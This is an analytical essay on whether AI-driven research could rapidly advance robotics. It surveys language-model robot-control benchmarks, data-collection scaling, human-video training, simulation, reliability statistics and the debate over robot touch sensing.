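A delay isn't acceptable at the moment of contact. When a robot hand is inserting a steel pin and the pin touches the rim of the hole, the fingers have to give way within a fraction of a second. A slow AI planner can only do this through a fast controller that already yields by the right amount, and somebody has to build or train that controller. If the AI does it, the AI is doing robotics research. The claim that no separate research would be needed is therefore too strong for delicate work, unless models become much faster.

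### How well models drive now

In October 2025, language models were well behind people at steering a wheeled robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning alone, without any handling of objects. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning routes in several steps and understanding social situations, and models with extra training in reasoning about physical space did no better. According to DIGITIMES, the six models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Several newer generations have since replaced both.

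In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published tests of newer models on robots that were harder to control. In one test, each model moved a simulated arm around a kitchen by sending seven numbers at a time for the hand's position, rotation and grip. After each movement, the model received a picture and force readings. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks.

Much of the difficulty was in locating things. When the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a cursor it could place on the camera image to get an object's name and distance, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading similarly helped models steer a robot dog, but extra reasoning time made little difference to most results. In tests on the physical dog, one model charged at its target's reflection in a glass door, and no model could complete a loop of the office corridors.

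The arm's scores are hard to compare with human ability because the researchers report no human score. A person who saw one still picture per move and had to type seven numbers would probably do badly too. The jump from 6% to 32% suggests that much of the failure came from the interface, which engineers can improve without waiting for a smarter model.

Models do better when they write programs out of ready-made functions. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) notes that VoxPoser, an earlier system, succeeded at 70–90% of real tasks, but only after people had prepared custom descriptions of each scene. In CaP-X, a newer project covered in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, researchers took those functions away. Models then struggled until several of them proposed programs and another agent merged the results. The combined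 system matched or beat programs written by people on four of seven tasks, according to Daily AI News, which reposted the article. This is the comparison with humans most favourable to AI in any of these tests, and it is with human programmers rather than human drivers.

CaP-X also used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write robot programs. The model's success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and it reached 76% on a physical arm. But the gain came from training scored by a simulator, whereas the teleoperation argument is about an AI that learns to use a new body by practising with it.

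Berman and colleagues tested something closer to that. They gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked them to plan every movement of the robot dog in advance, with no camera. Most models did poorly at first and improved after a few practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial after 20 practice runs. In the kitchen tests, most models did about as well when the researchers deleted most of each model's record of what it had done. So the models can correct a recent mistake, but there is little sign that they build up skill over hours as a human driver does.

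In the same study, language models also supervised a fast policy, as a slow planner would. A vision-language-action model proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On familiar tasks, supervision by any of the language models gave worse results than the policy achieved alone. Mythos Preview did worse because it overruled proposals that would have worked. On three new tasks that the policy could never complete by itself, some of the stronger models sometimes succeeded, though each had only 36 attempts. A supervisor is useful when the policy can't handle a task by itself, but current models can't reliably identify those cases.

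Newer models had the same trouble in November's Artificial Analysis test, where none of them could load a dishwasher after five practice attempts. The tests show fast progress at steering and structured handling, but none shows a model learning to operate an arbitrary robot as readily as people do.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

In the Asterisk debate, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, leaned towards the view that humanoid robots are of little use today because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If so, an AI that could control today's humanoids would immediately have thousands of bodies to operate, and factories would be making more. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without human labour within ten years.

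Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem. He considers robot hands much worse than human ones, and he puts at least as much weight on energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it won't be worth buying, however well an AI can operate it.

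Hardware and software can partly substitute for each other. Another participant in the hardware-or-software discussion points out that engineers now pay for better sensors, softer grippers and carefully controlled surroundings because the software is poor. With perfect control, cheap hardware could do many more jobs. Lee concedes that a large supply of cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, even if people had to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

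For household chores, Cotra seems to be right about today's robots. A robot made by students emptied a dishwasher and made a bed while a person operated it remotely, so its hardware was good enough, whereas language models controlling a simulated humanoid could not do comparable jobs. Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer, because you can't tell from a video a few minutes long whether the elbow will last a year. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be its price, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, even an AI that controlled robots perfectly would have to wait for new hardware.

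## The case that trials on real robots set the pace

Researchers can test an idea for a better language model entirely on a computer, by training a small version and scoring it on thousands of questions with known answers. But to test a better way for a robot to grasp a cup, they eventually have to use a real robot. Those trials run in real time, a person has to put the cup back after each attempt, and the gripper gradually wears out. An AI system that had a thousand such ideas a day would soon have a long queue of them waiting to be tested on robots.

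Because of this difference, Inference Magazine doubts that automated researchers would improve robots as fast as they improve AI itself. Mistakes are also more serious, since a failed attempt at driving a car can kill someone, while a failed attempt at a maths problem wastes only a little computing time. Google once tried to get around the shortage of practice with an "arm farm", a group of robot arms that attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed the project.

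Suppose a robotics project takes ten weeks: six for thinking and programming, and four for robot trials. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would finish the project in four weeks, which is only two and a half times faster. To speed it up further, the AI would have to cut the time spent on trials by choosing ideas better, using more robots or moving the trials into simulation.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

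Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that skill comes from practice and that in most fields AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. He is arguing against the idea that an AI able to automate AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it directly. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the jobs the tests stand for. He gives an example from programming, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. (SWE-bench is a widely used coding test.)

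Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist at all, so AI couldn't solve the problem by learning more from less data, which is the usual reply. Most of what exists is description and advice, and he compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is an exception because the text is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, today's coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

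Reed mentions robots only in passing in his essay, but his description fits motor control well. For example, books about pottery don't record how hard a potter's thumbs press on the clay.

Two parts of the argument are weaker for robots, though. Reed's most fundamental reason for distrusting simulation is that success in a market depends on preferences that aren't in any database until people act on them. The friction on a steel pin, by contrast, follows the same laws in every factory, and engineers can measure it. A robotics company also doesn't need customers throughout the economy before its robots can practise, because it can buy a hundred arms and a crate of pins. Robot data is scarce, but some exists and companies can pay to produce more, so more efficient learning would help.

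Reed also considers an AI that learns so quickly on the job that it needs little data in advance. He argues that its designers would still need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning algorithm was best. For robots, though, simulated tasks might be good enough to rank the algorithms, even if the simulator gets friction slightly wrong.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data he knew of contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in slightly less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT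 had would take 100,000 years.

The first figure is easy to reproduce. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its training data contains about 11 trillion words. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need roughly 90,000 years to finish it.

The forecast's least realistic assumption is a constant rate of data collection. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed 270,000 hours of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. That rate would eliminate most of the wait if it keeps growing or robots learn more efficiently.

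| Assumption | Time to collect enough data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumes | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week, the rate Generalist claims | About 1,700 years |
| The same rate, doubling every year | About 11 years |
| 10,000 hours a week, with ten halvings of the data a robot needs | Under 2 years |

The calculation also treats an hour of robot experience as equal to an hour of reading, but nobody knows how much reading an hour of robot experience is really equal to. Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models because physical work is more complex. But a robot that folds laundry doesn't need data about French history, and a vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on text and images from the internet.

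Goldberg counts only recordings that pair video with a robot's motor commands. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he excludes it because computers can't recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. His choice of what to count is the part of the calculation most open to challenge. Generalist's hours come largely from people wearing recording devices, so the faster rows of the table apply only if human movement is a good substitute for robot movement.

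Hours of data also don't measure variety. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data from its own robots in four years, far more than the one-year teleoperation set. But those robots only sort packages. They have sorted over 100 million, at around 500 an hour, and more sorting data wouldn't teach a robot a different task, such as making a bed.

The 100,000-year figure therefore illustrates well how little robot data there was in 2025, but it is a poor forecast. Goldberg's own forecast, in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), is much less extreme. He says humanoids won't be performing surgery or working as butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

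### How many trials it takes to trust a robot

Robots also need physical trials to show that they are reliable, and statistics sets a minimum number. Suppose a robot has the same probability *p* of failing on every attempt. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs a run of successes so long that a robot failing exactly that often would have at most a 5% chance of matching it:

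0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

At one minute per attempt, the required 30,000 attempts take 500 hours of robot time, or three weeks without a break. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000 attempts. One failure in 10,000 isn't an especially strict standard, since a robot that did 300 tasks a day would still fail about once a month.

A cleverer researcher can't change this arithmetic, but can often manage with fewer trials. A policy that fails one time in ten will almost certainly fail within the first 30 attempts, so a laboratory can discard it after half an hour. A hundred robots can complete the 30,000 attempts in five hours, though the laboratory has to pay for the extra robots. The calculation also applies only when each attempt is recorded simply as a success or a failure. An engineer who measures how close the pin came to jamming learns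 more from each trial, provided that the rare failures have the same causes as the near misses.

Improvements get harder to detect as robots get better. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 400 trials of each policy to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, or 13 hours of robot time in all. Telling 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each, or more than 150 hours. Research AI could therefore move quickly through the early stages of a problem and slow down sharply near the end, when it has to determine which of a hundred small changes made a good robot slightly better.

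Published results fall far short of the 30,000-trial standard. In April 2026, Generalist showed its GEN-1 model packing blocks 1,800 times in a row, which would show that failures are rarer than about 1 in 600. Its run of 86 folded T-shirts would show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 29. Both figures are generous, because they hold only if the company chose the runs before knowing how they would turn out.

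### Practising in a simulator

If most of the practice can happen in simulation, time on real robots is much less of a constraint. A physics simulator stores the position and speed of every object in a scene. At each step, often a few thousandths of a second, it adds up the forces from motors, gravity and contact, calculates each object's acceleration and updates its position and speed. The policy receives the new joint angles or a computer-generated image, outputs an action and receives a reward. A graphics processor can run thousands of these scenes at once. If 4,000 of them run at real-time speed, the policy gets more than five months of practice in an hour.

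Engineers call the random variation they use to train walking policies domain randomization. It can cover weights, motor strength, lighting and delays as well as the ground, and the policy has to do well on average:

*J*(π) = average of *R*(π, ξ) over many random settings ξ

Here *R* is the reward that policy π earns in a scene with settings ξ. The method even works when the robot's body varies. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, and that policy then controlled real robots without further training.

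This method has two limits when robots handle objects. One is that a policy may have to compromise between settings that call for different actions. For example, if a robot holds a cup weighing 3 newtons between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least 3/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. If μ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the force needed ranges from 7.5 newtons down to 1.9. A policy that can't detect slipping and adjust its grip will crush a paper cup if it always squeezes hard enough for the slipperiest one.

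Engineers are also limited to varying what the simulator represents. If it models the rim of a hole as a perfect circle, randomizing friction won't teach the policy to handle a burr on the edge.

Contact is hard to simulate because small differences can have large effects. In the standard model, friction holds two surfaces still until the sideways force exceeds μ, the coefficient of friction, times the force pressing them together, and then they slide. A tiny error in μ or either force can make a simulated pin stick when the real one would slide. Dust, moisture and wear also change μ. When the pin touches the hole in two places at once, the forces depend on how much the steel bends, perhaps by thousandths of a millimetre, but simulators often treat both parts as rigid to save time.

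Soft objects take far more numbers to describe than rigid ones. The position and orientation of a rigid pin take six numbers, while a shirt represented by a grid of 100 by 100 points takes 30,000, and the shirt also folds over and rubs against itself. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it, and that researchers regard accurate simulation of handling as a "Grand Challenge".

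In 2026 Nvidia summarised eight of its research papers on moving robots from simulation to the real world. The results get weaker as the contact gets more delicate. A navigation policy trained with no real robot data succeeded in around 80% of 20 real trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. Another policy learned to grasp from 2 million simulated movements across 8,000 objects. On real robots, it picked up unfamiliar objects from cluttered tables and shelves about 75% of the time, against 41% for an earlier method.

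In Nvidia's SPARR method for precise assembly, a policy learns the general strategy in simulation, and a second layer then practises on the real arm, using its camera to correct the simulator's errors. This raised success rates by 38% over the policy trained only in simulation and needed no human demonstrations. Nvidia sells the chips and software for this kind of training, so it has an interest in presenting the results well, but a major robotics conference accepted the papers.

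SPARR seems the most useful of these results for judging research AI. It still needs real trials, but only to correct a policy that already mostly works, and the robot can learn from them without a teacher. If this approach spreads, each new task might take hours of robot time instead of weeks.

### Simulators learned from video

Instead of writing down the laws of contact, researchers can train a neural network to predict them. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given an action. It might take a picture of a hand beside a cup, together with a movement command, and generate a video of the cup tipping over. A policy can then practise inside the predicted video. (Robots can also use such a model to plan ahead.)

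*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model for robots that learned from 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view. Ordinary video doesn't come with movement commands, so the researchers used "latent actions", compact numerical codes for what changed from one frame to the next. This lets the model learn from any video, but it then needs a smaller amount of robot data to connect the codes to motor commands.

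Learned simulators could represent spilling, tearing and crumpling, which take a lot of work to program. But a camera doesn't record force, and two grips that look identical can differ enough that one drops a cup. People also succeed at most everyday tasks, so videos of them contain few failures, and a model trained on those videos may predict success too often. Inference Magazine wrote of an earlier world model from Google DeepMind that such models were more likely to help with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control.

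### Learning from human hands

Human video could also train the policy directly. People already do the work, and recording them doesn't take a robot. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the wearer's wrist and finger positions in each frame and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent movements, which made each video a rough demonstration for the robot.

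The researchers then gave the model only a few teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on five difficult tasks, including separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 after 20,000. Each model had only about ten trials per task in each of two training runs, so the individual scores are rough, but the average rose with every increase in data.

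Robot data still mattered. Zheng and colleagues added an intermediate training stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings in matching scenes. With one further robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded shirts with 88% success. Models that skipped either the large human dataset or the matching stage failed.

In a smaller comparison, *HumanEgo* (2026) found that eight minutes of human video taught a robot to serve bread slightly better than 30 minutes of teleoperation taught a standard policy (57.5% against 52.5%). When the researchers used the same policy for both, human video led 95% to 65%. This is only one task, but the result suggests that Goldberg's rule that eight hours' work yields eight hours' data understates what a working day can produce.

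The evidence is less encouraging for fingers. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting how far the wrist would move fell by about 20%, but predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. The researchers suspect that errors in hand tracking hide small finger movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

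Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose only from 38% to 44% for one type of model and from 40% to 45% for the other. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so either increase could be due to chance.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Zheng and colleagues used more than ten times as much video, and they found that results depend heavily on how a model represents fingers. Joint angles worked best, while fingertip positions, which are close to what Yuan and colleagues used, gave inconsistent results. Human video clearly helps a robot bring its hand to the right place, but it is still unknown whether a robot can learn the last millimetre of inserting a pin from it.

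### Do robots have scaling laws?

Several robotics groups now report patterns like the scaling laws of language models. Zheng and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's error on human videos it hadn't seen:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(*D*)

They define *D* as hours of video, but with that definition the error would turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002. The line still reaches zero at roughly 3 million hours, so it has to flatten out before then.

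Generalist fits a power law instead, *L*(*D*) = (*D*_c/*D*)^α, where *D*_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Under this law, the error keeps falling as data grows but never reaches zero, and progress can be slow. If α were 0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. In Generalist's own results, the highest success rates still required more than 550 hours of recordings for the particular tasks, although one section of its 2025 announcement is titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

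By April 2026 the company claimed to have cut this to about one hour of robot data per task. Its model GEN-1 first learned from half a million hours of human activity. Generalist reports that GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99% on tasks where the previous model managed 64% and a model without the training on human activity managed 19%. It acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. Generalist tested a later model on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, after a single demonstration of each lasting 3 to 12 seconds. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59%, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

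The largest published experiment comes from another company, Dyna Robotics, which says it trained a model on more than 1 million hours of human video, or about 170 years of a person's waking life. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some additional training on robot data, average scores on 14 tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000 hours, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with 1 million.

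This is steady progress, but a thousand times more video added only 33 percentage points. At that rate, about 11 points per tenfold increase, the 10 million hours that Dyna hopes to collect would bring the average to around 64%. Individual tasks are much less predictable. Turning the key of a lockbox stayed at 0% in the first three results, up to 100,000 hours, and then reached 90% at a million.

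Outsiders can't easily check these claims. The research institute Ai2 describes its collection of over 720 hours as the largest open dataset of two-armed robots working at a table, and Generalist claims to have about 700 times as much human data. But the patterns recur across laboratories. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the variety of human video matters as well as the number of hours. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that, with about the same number of hours of data, training on one source instead of several made the wrist error at least 2.8 times larger.

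### ACT-2 and the laundry

The best evidence that a robot can be both adaptable and reliable comes from a company's test of its own product. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's wheeled home robot, Memo, folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. The clothes lay crumpled in piles or baskets in homes the robot had never seen, and Sunday didn't adjust the model for any of the homes. A typical fold took 2 minutes and 13 seconds.

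Sunday defined the task before testing. It excluded socks, underwear and accessories, and it counted a fold as a success if the robot folded and stacked the garment on its own. Staff graded neatness separately, and 98% of the finished folds earned four or five stars out of five. Some categories were small, with only 19 blouses and seven sleeveless tops. The website humanoid.guide points out that all of these figures come from the company's own evaluation. Sunday has published the videos of the attempts, so outsiders can check the grading but not how the company chose the homes.

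Seven failures in 785 attempts put the true failure rate between about 1 in 230 and 1 in 55, assuming that the homes were typical. That is far from 1 in 10,000, but a crumpled shirt does no harm. At the observed rate, a household that washed 20 garments a week would have to refold one every five or six weeks. Sunday could therefore show adequate reliability for laundry with about 30 hours of folding. A robot that handles hot oil or lifts a patient would need a much stricter and longer test.

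ACT-2 is also evidence against the idea that each new home requires new practice. Sunday first trained the model on recordings of people wearing its sensors, then improved it with trials on robots at the company. Without the human data, the robot folded 96% of garments in familiar surroundings but only 14% in unfamiliar ones. With all of the human data, it folded every garment in both settings, in 50 attempts each. The company also taught each of four copies of the model a different folding technique from one demonstration, and each copy then used its technique successfully on a garment it hadn't seen.

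Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 466* that if Sunday is right about this, robots may soon improve and spread faster. He relies on Sunday's figures and didn't test the robot himself. His conclusion seems reasonable for chores where an occasional failure is acceptable. Sunday has shown the same base model zipping, vacuuming and making coffee, but it hasn't yet measured how reliably the robot does any of these tasks.

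Sunday also found that a model's error on recorded movements correlated closely with its success on the robot, and the company uses this error to choose training data before running physical trials. If the method were dependable, research AI could try thousands of ideas on recordings and test only the best few on a robot.

However, two of Sunday's models had the same error, 0.0682, even though one succeeded 88% of the time and the other 64%. The first had trained on a quarter of the data, selected for quality, and the second on a random half. The error was a good guide to success when only the quantity of data changed, but not when the quality changed too, and researchers with a new idea usually change more than the quantity. So researchers can use the recordings to weed out bad ideas, but they still have to run the promising ones on a robot.

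### Putting imperfect robots to work

Goldberg thinks robots can collect the missing data while doing useful work. He proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules that engineers can understand, test and repair one at a time. In the pin task, a trained network might find the hole in the camera image. A conventional planner would then calculate a path for the arm, and a hand-written controller would move the pin in a small spiral until it dropped in. In *Is Data all you need?*, Goldberg (2024) says his group has applied such combinations to tasks including cable untangling, surgical suturing and bagging.

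A robot built this way can be good enough to sell before anyone has the data for a general-purpose model. It then records everything it does, and its developers use the recordings to improve it so that it can take on similar jobs. Ambi's machines, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Waymo's cars also collect data as they drive, and remote staff help when a car meets something unfamiliar.

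Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach through Ambi, but he expects models that learn everything from data to overtake engineering eventually. Other roboticists are divided. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate at a 2025 conference on whether "data will solve robotics and automation".

His timetable depends heavily on the size of the fleet. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. The roughly 16,000 humanoids made worldwide in 2025 would take about six years to record as much, if they all worked continuously and did sufficiently varied jobs. Most do neither, since so many go to entertainment and research.

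Goldberg's remedy also gives research AI more to do than one would expect from the data gap he describes. Planners, controllers and calibration programs are ordinary software whose parts a computer can test separately, and coding agents are already good at writing such software. They could shorten the months that engineers spend adapting a robot to a new warehouse. The robot would then start collecting data sooner, but it would still collect only one hour of data per hour of work.

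## The case that robots lack the touch and muscles for the job

Video of human hands doesn't record force, no matter how much of it robotics companies collect. If skilled handling depends on touch, even an AI that learned perfectly from video would lack some of the knowledge it needs, and a robot with stiff fingers and no sense of touch might not be able to use that knowledge anyway.

Rodney Brooks makes this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He started building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992 and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investment with the humanoid makers he criticises.

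### Why video may be the wrong data

Brooks begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language, three fields in which learning from huge amounts of data replaced older methods. In each, he argues, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited learning. Speech systems cut a recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. These techniques came from telephone engineers, who had worked out how much of a voice they could remove before listeners stopped understanding it. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and check the whole picture for the same small patterns, a structure its inventor modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into tokens and turn each one into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), so that words with similar uses get similar lists.

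Touch has no equivalent of the telephone, the camera or writing. People have never had a way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a learning system needs.

Yet hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fails several times to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

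Figure and Tesla both said in 2025 that they would train humanoids on video of people. Brooks concludes that they were collecting the wrong data. He also thinks robotics companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A standard policy maps the current sensor readings directly to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The comparison with speech, images and language is suggestive, but the example of language weakens Brooks's argument. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the physical world to use words well, and Brooks acknowledges that language models managed without it. A reader asked in the comments whether enough video might surprise people in the same way. The difference that favours Brooks is that language models are trained on the kind of data they have to produce, while video doesn't record the forces a robot has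 to produce.

The match videos are less decisive than they look. The woman did light the match, and she had learned the task with full feeling and had no time to develop another technique, whereas a robot would learn from the start with whatever sensors it had. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel, as he often does. The bag is a better example than the match because a camera can't see inside a bag.

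Brooks is inconsistent about speed. He told one reader that humanoid makers are betting on matching people "at the same speed as humans", and told another, "I am not arguing about speed here." This matters for his forecast because a slow robot that works around the clock could still pay for itself.

### What Brooks has predicted since

In the essay, Brooks forecasts that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he repeats a broader prediction from March 2025, that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He is confident that companies' data and learning goal will remain wrong for the next ten years, but less sure of his further argument that learning may not be the right approach at all.

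In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept an older prediction that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, "I hope", by 2040. A month later, he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations.

Elon Musk, by contrast, said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*. Musk and Brooks could both be right, since a company can sell a robot that isn't dexterous. It is also hard to judge what counts as "pathetic". Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years and Timothy B. Lee's forecast are both based on research done by people, not AI.

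### What a human hand feels and lifts

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites densities of up to 241 touch fibres per square centimetre in the fingertips and about 58 in the palm.

The receptors come in four main kinds. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and convey shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and also detect vibration. Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches, and the fibres linked to them also carry information about the strength and direction of a grip, according to *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons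 measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

People also press, slide and shift their fingers to learn more about an object. An Oxford engineer argues in Superinteressante's *A ciência do toque humano* that, for this reason, a map of pressure across the skin isn't the same as touch.

Human hands are also strong. According to figures that Inference Magazine quotes, an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, compared with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, made by the British company Shadow Robot. Both robot hands are older designs, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest ones on sale now.

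Inference Magazine also compared the 17,000 receptors with the 94 touch sensors on a Unitree hand, but the figure of 94 is out of date. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes touch as a selling point for new hands and gives much higher sensor counts. *Tactile Robotics* (2025) shows that some laboratory hands had hundreds of sensors long ago.

| Hand | Touch sensors |
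|---|---|
| Human hand | About 17,000 receptors |
| Shadow hand with added skin, about 2000–2010 | 355 |
| Gifu Hand III, about 2000–2010 | 624 |
| Unitree hand in Inference Magazine's comparison | 94 |
| PaXini DexH13, 2026 | 1,140 |
| Xiaomi's hand, 2026 | 1,500 |

A human hand still has more than ten times as many touch sensors as the best of these. But some individual sensors are already very sensitive. Sanctuary AI reports that its sensors detect a force of 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram. A research fingertip called Digit 360 uses a camera to record how its surface bends and has millions of measuring points, but nobody sells it.

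The older hands give reason to doubt that a lack of sensors is the main obstacle. The Gifu hand had over six times as many sensors as the Unitree hand, yet Brooks himself says that no human-like robot hand has shown much general dexterity.

### How much touch a robot needs

Recent experiments suggest robots can do some finger work with far fewer sensors than people have. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a Shadow hand that kept 93% of its performance when researchers cut its sensors from 92 to 21. *Tactile Genesis* (2026) found in simulation that 200 sensors spread over the whole hand were enough for every task it tested. Covering only the fingertips worked much worse, while adding sensors to the same area made little difference. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Which Taxels, Not How Many*, trained policies for three robot hands to grasp objects and rotate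 them in the palm. A few sensors in the places objects touched most often worked as well as far more spread evenly, and sensors in places objects rarely touched were no better than none.

These tasks are much simpler than finding a key in a pocket, which requires recognising an object by touch. But they suggest that how robots use the sensors they have matters more than the gap between 1,500 and 17,000.

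Most research on training robot hands doesn't use physical touch sensors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 113 papers on training methods, and 63 of them used the word "tactile", but in only eight did the robot have physical touch sensors that the finished policy read. The designers of one hand, ORCA, left touch out of their reinforcement learning because it was too complicated to model accurately. Other researchers have trained hands to rotate objects with little or no touch sensing. One policy did it without vision, using 16 sensors that reported only contact or no contact, and another used neither vision nor touch, relying on the positions of the finger joints.

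Touch sensing also lacks shared standards. Manufacturers use at least three kinds of sensor. Some measure how a material's electrical resistance changes under pressure, others measure changes in a magnetic field or electric charge, and others film a soft surface from inside. Data collected with one kind of sensor is hard to reuse on a robot hand that has another. Rich Walker, the director of Shadow Robot, says in Smith's *Handle with care* that there is "no engineering science of touch" that designers can use to work out which sensors a given object requires. This supports Brooks's point that touch has no equivalent of the camera.

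Researchers have started to build something close to the processing step that Brooks says speech and images had and touch didn't. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch trained a humanoid's policy to predict how touch and force would change during a task, as well as what to do next. CHIP's *Dotykowe sny. Przełomowa sztuczna inteligencja uczy roboty humanoidalne ludzkiej zręczności* (2026) explains that the policy predicts a compressed summary of the touch signal instead of every raw reading, so that it learns the pattern of contact and ignores sensor noise.

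Research AI could help a great deal here. Choosing where sensors go and how to compress their readings takes many training runs. The *Tactile Genesis* simulator can run more than 20,000 scenes at once on one graphics processor, and it simulates sensors that drift or fail. Research AI would still have to check the results on real robot skin, but it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to invent a new sensor.

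### Why small motors make poor muscles

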